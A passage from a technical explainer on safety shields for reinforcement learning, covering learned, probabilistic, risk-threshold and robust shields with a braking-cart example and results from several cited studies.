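RPNI finds a correct automaton once the data include a set of sequences called a characteristic set. But Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their data may never include it, even in the limit, because the shield interferes with exploration. They argue that training still becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough, because the data will then cover the part of the system that the shield lets the agent reach. This result puts no bound on how long that takes, so it doesn't rule out an accident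 in any particular episode.

The method also assumes that the agent's and the environment's moves together determine the result of each step, and that the shield can observe the environment's move. Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from their test systems. For the cart, the shield would have to observe how strongly the brakes respond in each step.

Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. On every task, agents with a dynamic shield had the fewest training episodes with violations on average. The number fell by about 77% in a simulated car race and by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a small grid world with a second robot that moves at random. In that grid world, however, the trained controllers were less safe than those trained without a shield, completing 73% of test episodes without a violation compared with 80%. The researchers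 suspect that the shield also blocked some useful exploration. In a taxi task, by contrast, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 57% to 100%.

### Merging by statistical test

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) allow randomness that the shield can't observe. Their program also builds a tree of histories, but it merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them. This produces an MDP with estimated probabilities. The shield computed from it blocks an action if it gives less than 95% of the safest action's chance of staying safe for the next two steps.

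The designer supplies a function that reduces each state to what matters for safety. In the experiments, an agent crossed slippery grids with pits, and the function kept only the type of ground and which neighbouring cells contained a pit. The program rebuilt the shield after every 1,000 episodes, 30 times in all.

Tappler and colleagues use two rules for actions without data. During training, they assume that an untried action leaves the agent where it is, which encourages exploration. For the final shield, they propose assuming that such an action causes a violation. If the second rule applied from the beginning, the agent could not act at all.

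Neither rule helps if the agent has tried an action but hasn't seen all its outcomes. Suppose the cart slides with probability 0.1 when it brakes at speed 2. There is a 35% chance that ten attempts to brake in cell 5 all succeed. If they do, the learned model includes only the harmless outcome of braking, so even the cautious final shield treats cell 5 at speed 2 as safe. Tappler and colleagues state that models learned from a finite amount of data come with no guarantees.

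The results on 24 grids were mixed. In one set of grids, the direct route ran past the pits. Shields made no difference on the three smallest of these. On the fourth, agents with a learned shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and agents without one needed about twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In another set, where the pits were farther from the best routes, learned shields hardly changed the reward or the number of violations.

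On a third set of grids, which had walls, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had cells. For the three smallest of these grids, the model had more states than cells, because the reduced description had merged cells that behave differently and the learning algorithm needed extra states to tell them apart by their histories.

### Futures simulated by a neural network

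When observations are camera images, there may be no finite set of states to count. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, use an existing system, DreamerV3, to train a neural network to predict what happens next. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures with this network and calculates the share that contain a violation. If the share is too high, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action instead.

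Suppose the shield looks n steps ahead, and its estimate of the probability of staying safe should be within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ. The paper proves that m simulated futures are enough if

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 2,952 futures. But the theorem also requires the learned model's error in every state to be at most ε²/(2n²), measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With ε = 0.05 and n = 20, the limit is about 0.000003. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and note that it may hold only once the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space, although exploring the part relevant to safety may be enough.

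Even with a perfect model, simulation can only estimate a risk. If none of 2,952 simulated futures contains a violation, the risk could still be about 0.1%, by the same rule that applies to real trials. Such a network also can't provide a useful transition graph. It typically gives almost every next state some positive probability, so nearly every transition would count as possible and no winning region would remain. Rounding small probabilities to zero would produce a graph with fewer transitions, but it might remove one that leads to an accident.

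Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method can't match the guarantees of classical shields, but it does reduce violations. In one navigation task, the agent with the simplest version of their method committed 9,354 violations in a million frames of training, compared with 24,996 for an agent that used the same kind of network and a penalty for violations but no shield. The shielded agent earned a slightly lower reward. In a task with a car, the shielded agent committed 11,423 violations and the unshielded one 28,639.

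### Collecting data before a shield exists

An agent needs data to build a shield, but it can't collect that data safely without one. Tappler and colleagues accept that their agent has to commit some safety violations first, so their method suits simulators and machines that can withstand a few accidents.

The number of accidents depends on how well the agent generalises. Suppose the cart starts without a model and treats untried actions as harmless, as in dynamic shielding, and a program rebuilds the shield after every accident. The finished 18-state shield blocks 12 state-action pairs. Every accident reveals at least one of these pairs, either the one that sent the cart over the edge or one that took it to a state already known to be dangerous, so there can be at most 12 accidents. If the program treats each battery level, destination and parcel colour separately, the limit rises to 1,440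 by the same argument.

Visiting every pair 764 times would be much worse, causing at least 4,584 accidents, because six of the pairs always send the cart over the edge. A program doesn't need to collect all these data, since it can block an action permanently after one accident.

The designer can avoid accidents altogether by removing the danger during data collection. The cart's brakes work the same way whether or not there is a drop at the end of the track, so the cart can practise on a level floor with a painted line at cell 6 and cross the line repeatedly without harm. This is harder when the harm is part of what the agent must learn, as with a patient's reaction to a drug.

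### Adding transitions that nobody observed

Known physics can fill in transitions that are missing from the data. If an action affects the cart's speed in the same way in every cell, the agent only has to learn nine combinations of speed and action instead of 54. With a minimum probability of 0.01, it needs 586 visits to each, or 5,274 in total, and it can make all of them far from the edge. If the cart slides while braking in cell 1, the program adds the same slide to every other cell, including cell 5, where the cart has never braked. The rule has to be right, because data from the other cells would not reveal an oil patch in cell 5.

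A designer can also specify the possible transitions with a rule, without any data. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) does this and uses separate models for safety and performance. Dyna-Q stores its experience in a model and learns from simulated steps as well as real ones. The designer supplies the possible transitions and a safe fallback controller, and the agent's learned model is used only to choose good actions among the safe ones. If the agent's planned actions would be unsafe within the next few steps, a program simulates how the agent would perform with the shield in place, and the agent uses the result to choose its next action. Errors in the learned model can therefore reduce reward but do not affect safety.

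The tests used small grids where new obstacles appeared after training. An agent whose shield replaced unsafe actions with "stop" remained stuck in front of the obstacles. With a prediction horizon of one step, the agent found a way around them, and its routes were on average about 6% longer than the best possible ones.

These obstacles were stationary. For moving obstacles, Jin and colleagues describe a rule that an obstacle can move at most one cell per step. The shield must then treat every cell the obstacle could have reached as possibly occupied, even if the obstacle has never been seen there. After three steps, that is up to 25 cells, more than half the cells in each grid in their experiments. Such a rule protects the agent from the first step onward, but it may leave the agent very little room to move.

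Starting with such a generous rule and deleting the transitions that never show up in the data brings back the original difficulty, because a deleted transition may still be possible. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, a designer can delete an outcome after 299 visits without it, but the resulting shield is safe only with some level of confidence. A deletion is certain to be correct only if another assumption links what the agent saw to what it didn't see, as with the new cart whose brakes always lower the speed by the same amount.

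## When avoiding every possible accident is too strict

Suppose the cart's brake fails with probability 0.001 each time the agent uses it, and a failed brake leaves the speed unchanged. Every moving cart is then in a dangerous state, as in the earlier model where "brake" may always fail, so a shield with an absolute guarantee never lets a stationary cart accelerate.

In most of these states, the real risk is tiny. If failures are independent, a cart at speed 1 that keeps braking goes over the edge only if the brake fails in every remaining cell:

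| Starting cell, at speed 1 | Failures in a row before the drop | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 2 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001 |

If a million carts started from cell 0 every second, one such accident would happen about every 32,000 years. The transition graph doesn't distinguish cell 0 from cell 5, where a single failure is enough to cause an accident.

### At most one failure

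A designer can exclude long runs of bad luck without using probabilities, by assuming that the brake fails at most once per trip. The model then needs one extra bit, which records whether the failure has happened. This gives 36 states, and the safety game runs on them as before:

| The brake's one failure | Dangerous states | Allowed pairs of cell, speed and action |
|---|---|---|
| Has not happened yet | cell 5 at speed 1; cells 3, 4 and 5 at speed 2 | 31 of 54 |
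| Has happened | cell 5 at speed 2 | 42 of 54 |

Cell 4 at speed 1 is safe because a failure there takes the cart to cell 5, and the brake is then certain to work. Cell 3 at speed 2 is dangerous because a failure takes the cart to cell 5 at speed 2, where even a working brake may not stop it in time. The cart can now make deliveries as far as cell 4, but it can't enter cell 5 until the brake has failed once.

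The shield becomes more permissive after a failure, when a real brake should be trusted less. The designer can correct this by sending the cart for repair after the first failure. Longer trips also make a second failure more likely. If failures are independent, the brake fails at least twice on about one in 22,000 trips with ten brakings, but on 26% of trips with 1,000 brakings. Allowing for more failures makes the shield stricter. Once it allows for six, it is as strict as a shield with no limit on failures, because six are enough to carry a cart from cell 0 over the edge.

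### Limiting the risk of each action

The alternative is to put the probabilities back and accept a small risk. Let rₕ(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state, r₀(s) = 0 and

rₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a)(s′) · rₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the backward search from the safety game with numbers instead of yes and no. A weighted average over the outcomes replaces the question whether some outcome is bad, and the minimum over the actions replaces the question whether every action is.

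Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the lowest risk within h steps after taking it is at most a threshold ε. The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. If the exact risks are too hard to compute, upper bounds are enough.

For the cart, suppose that a working brake lowers the speed by 1 or by 2 equally often, and that "accelerate" raises the speed half the time. With a horizon of at least six steps, the lowest risks near the edge are:

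| Cell | At speed 1 | At speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0000001% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 50% |

With ε = 1%, the shield allows the same 42 pairs as the original shield for a brake that never fails, so the cart can move again. It can still reach cell 5 at speed 2, but only if the brake fails in cell 3 at speed 2, which happens with probability 0.001.

With a stricter threshold, the shield can let the cart reach a state where no action meets the threshold. If ε = 0.1%, the shield lets the cart accelerate from cell 2 at speed 1, because the average risk of the two outcomes is only 0.075%. But half the time, the cart ends up in cell 4 at speed 2, where even braking has a risk of 0.15%. A shield with an absolute guarantee avoids this problem because it allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region.

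### Risk relative to the safest action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, an earlier version of the Pac-Man study, avoid such dead ends by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. The shield always allows at least one action. The designer can change δ during operation without recomputing the risks, for instance by lowering it while the agent makes no progress and restoring it afterwards.

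The relative rule behaves oddly when the lowest risk is very small or very large. With δ = 0.5, the rule allows at most twice the lowest risk. In cell 4 at speed 1, the shield blocks coasting, which has a risk of 0.1%, because braking has a thousandth of that risk. In cell 5 at speed 2, it allows coasting, which is certain to send the cart over the edge, because braking has a risk of slightly more than 50%. A stationary cart can stay put at no risk, so for every δ above 0 the shield forbids it to accelerate and the cart never moves, which is the problem the relative rule was meant to solve.

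In Pac-Man, where ghosts make most positions somewhat risky, the rule worked better. Jansen and colleagues trained each agent for 300 episodes with a shield that looked ten steps ahead:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being encircled. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer.

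### Why the horizon is finite

A longer horizon would detect the encirclement, but an unlimited one causes a different problem. Suppose a drone can't land, and each step in the air carries a 0.1% risk of an accident whatever the agent does. The risk is about 2% over 20 steps, but without a time limit it is 100% for every action, so no action meets any threshold below 100%. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a risk threshold with an unlimited horizon is almost as conservative as an absolute guarantee.

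The word "almost" can be made precise for finite models. An agent that stays among dangerous states eventually has an accident with probability one, by the argument given earlier for reaching a goal in a finite model. It can avoid this only by reaching the winning region and staying there. The lowest risk without a time limit is therefore the probability that the agent fails to reach the winning region under its best strategy. The cart can reach it by stopping, so its risks stay small over any horizon. The drone has no winning region, so it eventually has an accident with probability one.

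Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that their model of the ghosts is an approximation, so its errors accumulate as the horizon grows.

### A drone in the wind

The survey demonstrates risk thresholds with a drone that delivers a package among buildings. Each cell of the grid has its own wind direction, and with a probability of 5% the wind pushes the drone that way. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with three shielded ones over 400,000 training steps. All three shields looked 20 steps ahead:

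| Shield | Route after training |
|---|---|
| None | the shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings |
| ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.03 | between the buildings, but slightly farther from the walls |
| ε = 0 | the longest, all the way around the building |

Fewer violations occurred at lower thresholds. The two agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the one with ε = 0. The agent with ε = 0 lost some reward because the detour takes longer. These results come from a single map, though, where the passage between the buildings was just wide enough for a 3% limit. If the passage had been narrower, the drone might have had to take the detour at 3% as well.

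### What a threshold does not guarantee

With a threshold of 3%, more than 3% of flights can still end in a crash. The shield checks each action separately and assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may not.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states and a 10% limit on the probability of an accident over four steps. In each state, action A is safe, while action B leads to an accident with probability 0.1. A policy meets the limit if it takes B at most once. But the shield allows B in every state, since the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

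The shield could instead remember that the agent has already taken B and block it from then on. Könighofer and colleagues decide against this because such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict the agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield with a memory cannot be both safe and maximally permissive, although a shield with an absolute guarantee is both.

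In essence, their example uses a fair coin to decide whether a robot enters the left or the right room. In each room, one action is safe and the other certainly destroys the robot. The designer accepts a total risk of 50%.

| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | risky action | safe action | 50% |
| 2 | safe action | risky action | 50% |
| 3 | risky action | risky action | 100% |

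A maximally permissive shield must not interfere with policy 1 or policy 2, so it has to allow the risky action in the left room for policy 1 and in the right room for policy 2. It then never interferes with policy 3, which always destroys the robot. When the robot chooses the risky action in the left room, the shield cannot distinguish policy 1 from policy 3, because they differ only in what the robot would have done in the right room. Heck and colleagues construct such a five-state example for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%.

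The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero. Policy 1 is then unsafe too, and the choice in the left room is enough to prove it, because one bad path breaks an absolute guarantee. A risk, however, is a sum over all paths, and the shield observes only one of them.

### Four ways to compromise

Since no shield has both properties, Heck and colleagues propose several that keep one and weaken the other. The shields differ in their assumptions about the paths the agent did not take.

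The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. At each step, it takes the difference between the risk of the agent's choice and the lowest possible risk, multiplies it by the probability of getting that far, and adds the result to a running total. It intervenes when the total exceeds the accepted risk minus the lowest risk at the start. In the coin example, the risky action adds ½ · 1 = 50% to the total in either room, which is just within the limit. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it also allows policy 3.

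The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst about the other paths. When the robot is in the left room, the shield assumes that it would have chosen the risky action in the right room, and vice versa, so it blocks the risky action in both. The 50% limit always holds, but this shield allows no more actions than a shield with an absolute guarantee.

A *saturated shield* lies in between. It is safe, but any shield that allowed everything it does and more would be unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only in the left room and another only in the right. A third allows it in each room if the agent chooses it with probability at most 50%. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and provides no way to compute one.

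They therefore build a *constructed shield* step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. A program then goes through a log of choices the agent wanted to make. It allows each one if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters because an early, useless addition may use up allowed risk that a later one needs. The log can come from earlier runs, or the program can extend the shield after every episode of training.

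The program must not extend the shield during an episode, although this seems harmless. Suppose the shield starts with no risky choices. If the coin sends the robot to the left room, the program adds the risky action there, which is safe on its own. If the coin sends the robot to the right room, the program adds the other risky action instead, so the robot would be destroyed in either case.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table gives the results at a limit of 20% for an agent that ignores safety. Each entry shows the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, followed by the resulting risk. The additive shield changes Jansen and colleagues' rule to limit the difference from the lowest risk rather than the ratio to it.

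| Task | Risk without a shield | Absolute guarantee | Additive shield | Constructed during training | Constructed from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2%; 0% | 74%; 12.5% | 94%; 12.5% | 97%; 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77%; 0% | 100%; 47.9% | 87%; 6.2% | 91%; 9.7% |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0% | 21%; 0% | 100%; 24.0% | 54%; 16.0% | 66%; 20.0% |
| Drone, large grid | 91.2% | 16%; 0% | 92%; 13.9% | 73%; 19.7% | 74%; 20.0% |

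The additive shield allowed everything on two tasks and so exceeded the limit. On the large grid, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the constructed shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. In the corridor, the agent met the limit without a shield, yet the shield with an absolute guarantee blocked 98% of its choices, and even the constructed shields blocked a few.

Jansen and colleagues' original rule, which uses the ratio, did no better than an absolute guarantee on any of these tasks. The lowest risk at the start was zero in all of them, as it is for the stationary cart.

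When the agent on the small drone grid acted at random, the constructed shields were no more permissive than the shield with an absolute guarantee. They usually needed about 40,000 construction steps to approach their final permissiveness. In operation, they handled between 700 and 2,300 queries per second and used less than 500 megabytes of memory, which is practical for many robots. But the program needs the exact probability of every transition.

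### Estimating the probabilities during training

Two methods from 2026 drop this requirement. In the one by Brorholt and colleagues, the designer supplies the transition graph, and a program estimates the probabilities while the agent trains. Because the graph shows every possible outcome, the program keeps a positive probability even for those that have not occurred yet.

The program computes an interval for the probability of each transition. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. As the data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the two shields become more alike.

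In the standard setting, the shield was robust, looked 100 steps ahead and had a limit of 5%. The program recomputed the shield every 1,000 episodes. If no action met the limit, the shield allowed actions within one percentage point of the safest.

A robust shield treats untried actions as risky, so it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action in 5% of steps, regardless of the shield. When they restricted the random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. With unrestricted random actions, however, the shield gives no safety guarantee during training.

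The final policies didn't always meet the limit either. In a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. The agent had found a mediocre route early on, and the shield kept it there because the alternatives had less data and therefore wider intervals. In an environment with a gravity well, by contrast, 3.9% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 99.2% for an unshielded agent, which got more reward by flying close to the well.

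The same environment shows how strongly the horizon affects the result:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

A horizon shorter than the task can leave out most of the risk. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no accidents.

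### Guarding against a range of probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects the data before the agent starts to learn. A simulator tries every action in every state, and a program computes an interval for each transition probability. If the brake fails once in 1,000 tests, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. With 20 failures in 20,000 tests, it runs from about 0.06% to 0.15%. The paper uses wider intervals than these so that, with 95% confidence, every interval contains its true probability.

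The shield then has to keep the risk within the limit for every combination of probabilities in these intervals. It uses a risk budget that starts at the accepted risk. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state in the worst case. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the least favourable probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.

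In the coin example, the robot starts with a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to one room and 0% to the other, which permits the risky action only in the first, but it can't assign 100% to both. The paper proves that every policy the shield permits is safe and that, under mild conditions, a safe policy loses no reward under the shield. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because their shield observes only what the agent does in the room it enters. Here the agent has to commit to a budget for each room before the coin lands, which gives the shield the missing information about the other room.

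The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, on two variants each of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield met the limit. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield computed from the true probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the limit when samples were scarce.

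The robust shields stayed within the risk limit in these tests, but each test covered only 15 episodes in each of three training runs. Since 45 episodes without a violation are compatible with a risk of 6%, the main support for the method is its proof. The accepted risk also doesn't include the chance that the intervals are wrong. At 95% confidence, they miss a true probability in up to 5% of cases, and then the limit may not hold.

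At 20,000 samples per pair, modelling the cart takes about a million samples, or 130 million if the model includes the battery, destination and parcel colour. Leaving out variables therefore saves even more data here than it does for an absolute guarantee, but it is also harder to justify.

### Merging states when probabilities count

In a model without probabilities, a designer can safely merge states that behave differently by including every transition that any of them has. Merging is harder when transitions have probabilities. Suppose the brake fails with probability 0.1 when the battery is low and 0.001 otherwise, and the battery is low on one trip in ten. A model that leaves out the battery must use one failure probability for both cases, and the average is 0.0109.

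This average is correct for one braking on a randomly chosen trip. But a cart in cell 4 at speed 1 goes over the edge only if the brake fails twice:

| | Probability of two failures in a row |
|---|---|
| Model with the average | 0.0109² ≈ 0.012% |
| Real cart, averaged over all trips | 0.9 · 0.001² + 0.1 · 0.1² ≈ 0.1% |
| Real cart with a low battery | 0.1² = 1% |

The actual average risk is more than eight times what the model predicts, even though the model's transition graph is complete. After one failure, the battery is probably low, so a second failure is much more likely than the model predicts.

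One solution is to merge two states only if, for every action, both have the same probability of moving to each abstract state. States that differ only in the colour of the cart's parcel can be merged if colour has no effect on the motion, but states that differ in battery level can't be merged in this example. The other solution is to give the merged transition a range of probabilities that covers all the merged states, here from 0.001 to 0.1. The shield then uses the worst value in that range, which gives a risk of 1% in cell 4. This is safe but too strict for a cart with a full battery.

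Even a variable that never affects the motion can affect how permissive a shield can be. Suppose an action has a risk of 3%, the limit is 1%, and a third of all parcels turn out to be red once the trip has begun. An agent that takes the risk only for red parcels has a total risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but a shield without access to the colour can't verify this. It could let the agent take the risk at random on a third of trips, but the agent would then lose the benefit of taking it specifically for red parcels. For an absolute guarantee, the colour makes no difference, because whether the agent can be certain of avoiding an accident after the action doesn't depend on it.

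*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accordingly gives different conditions for the two properties. A shield computed from a finite abstraction keeps the real system within the limit, even if that system has infinitely many states. The proof that the shield does not reduce a safe policy's reward also requires the sequence of abstract states and actions to determine the sequence of real ones. This holds for a battery that starts full and drains by a fixed amount at each speed, but not for a parcel with a random colour. Heck and colleagues assume that the whole MDP is known and leave shields on reduced models to future work.
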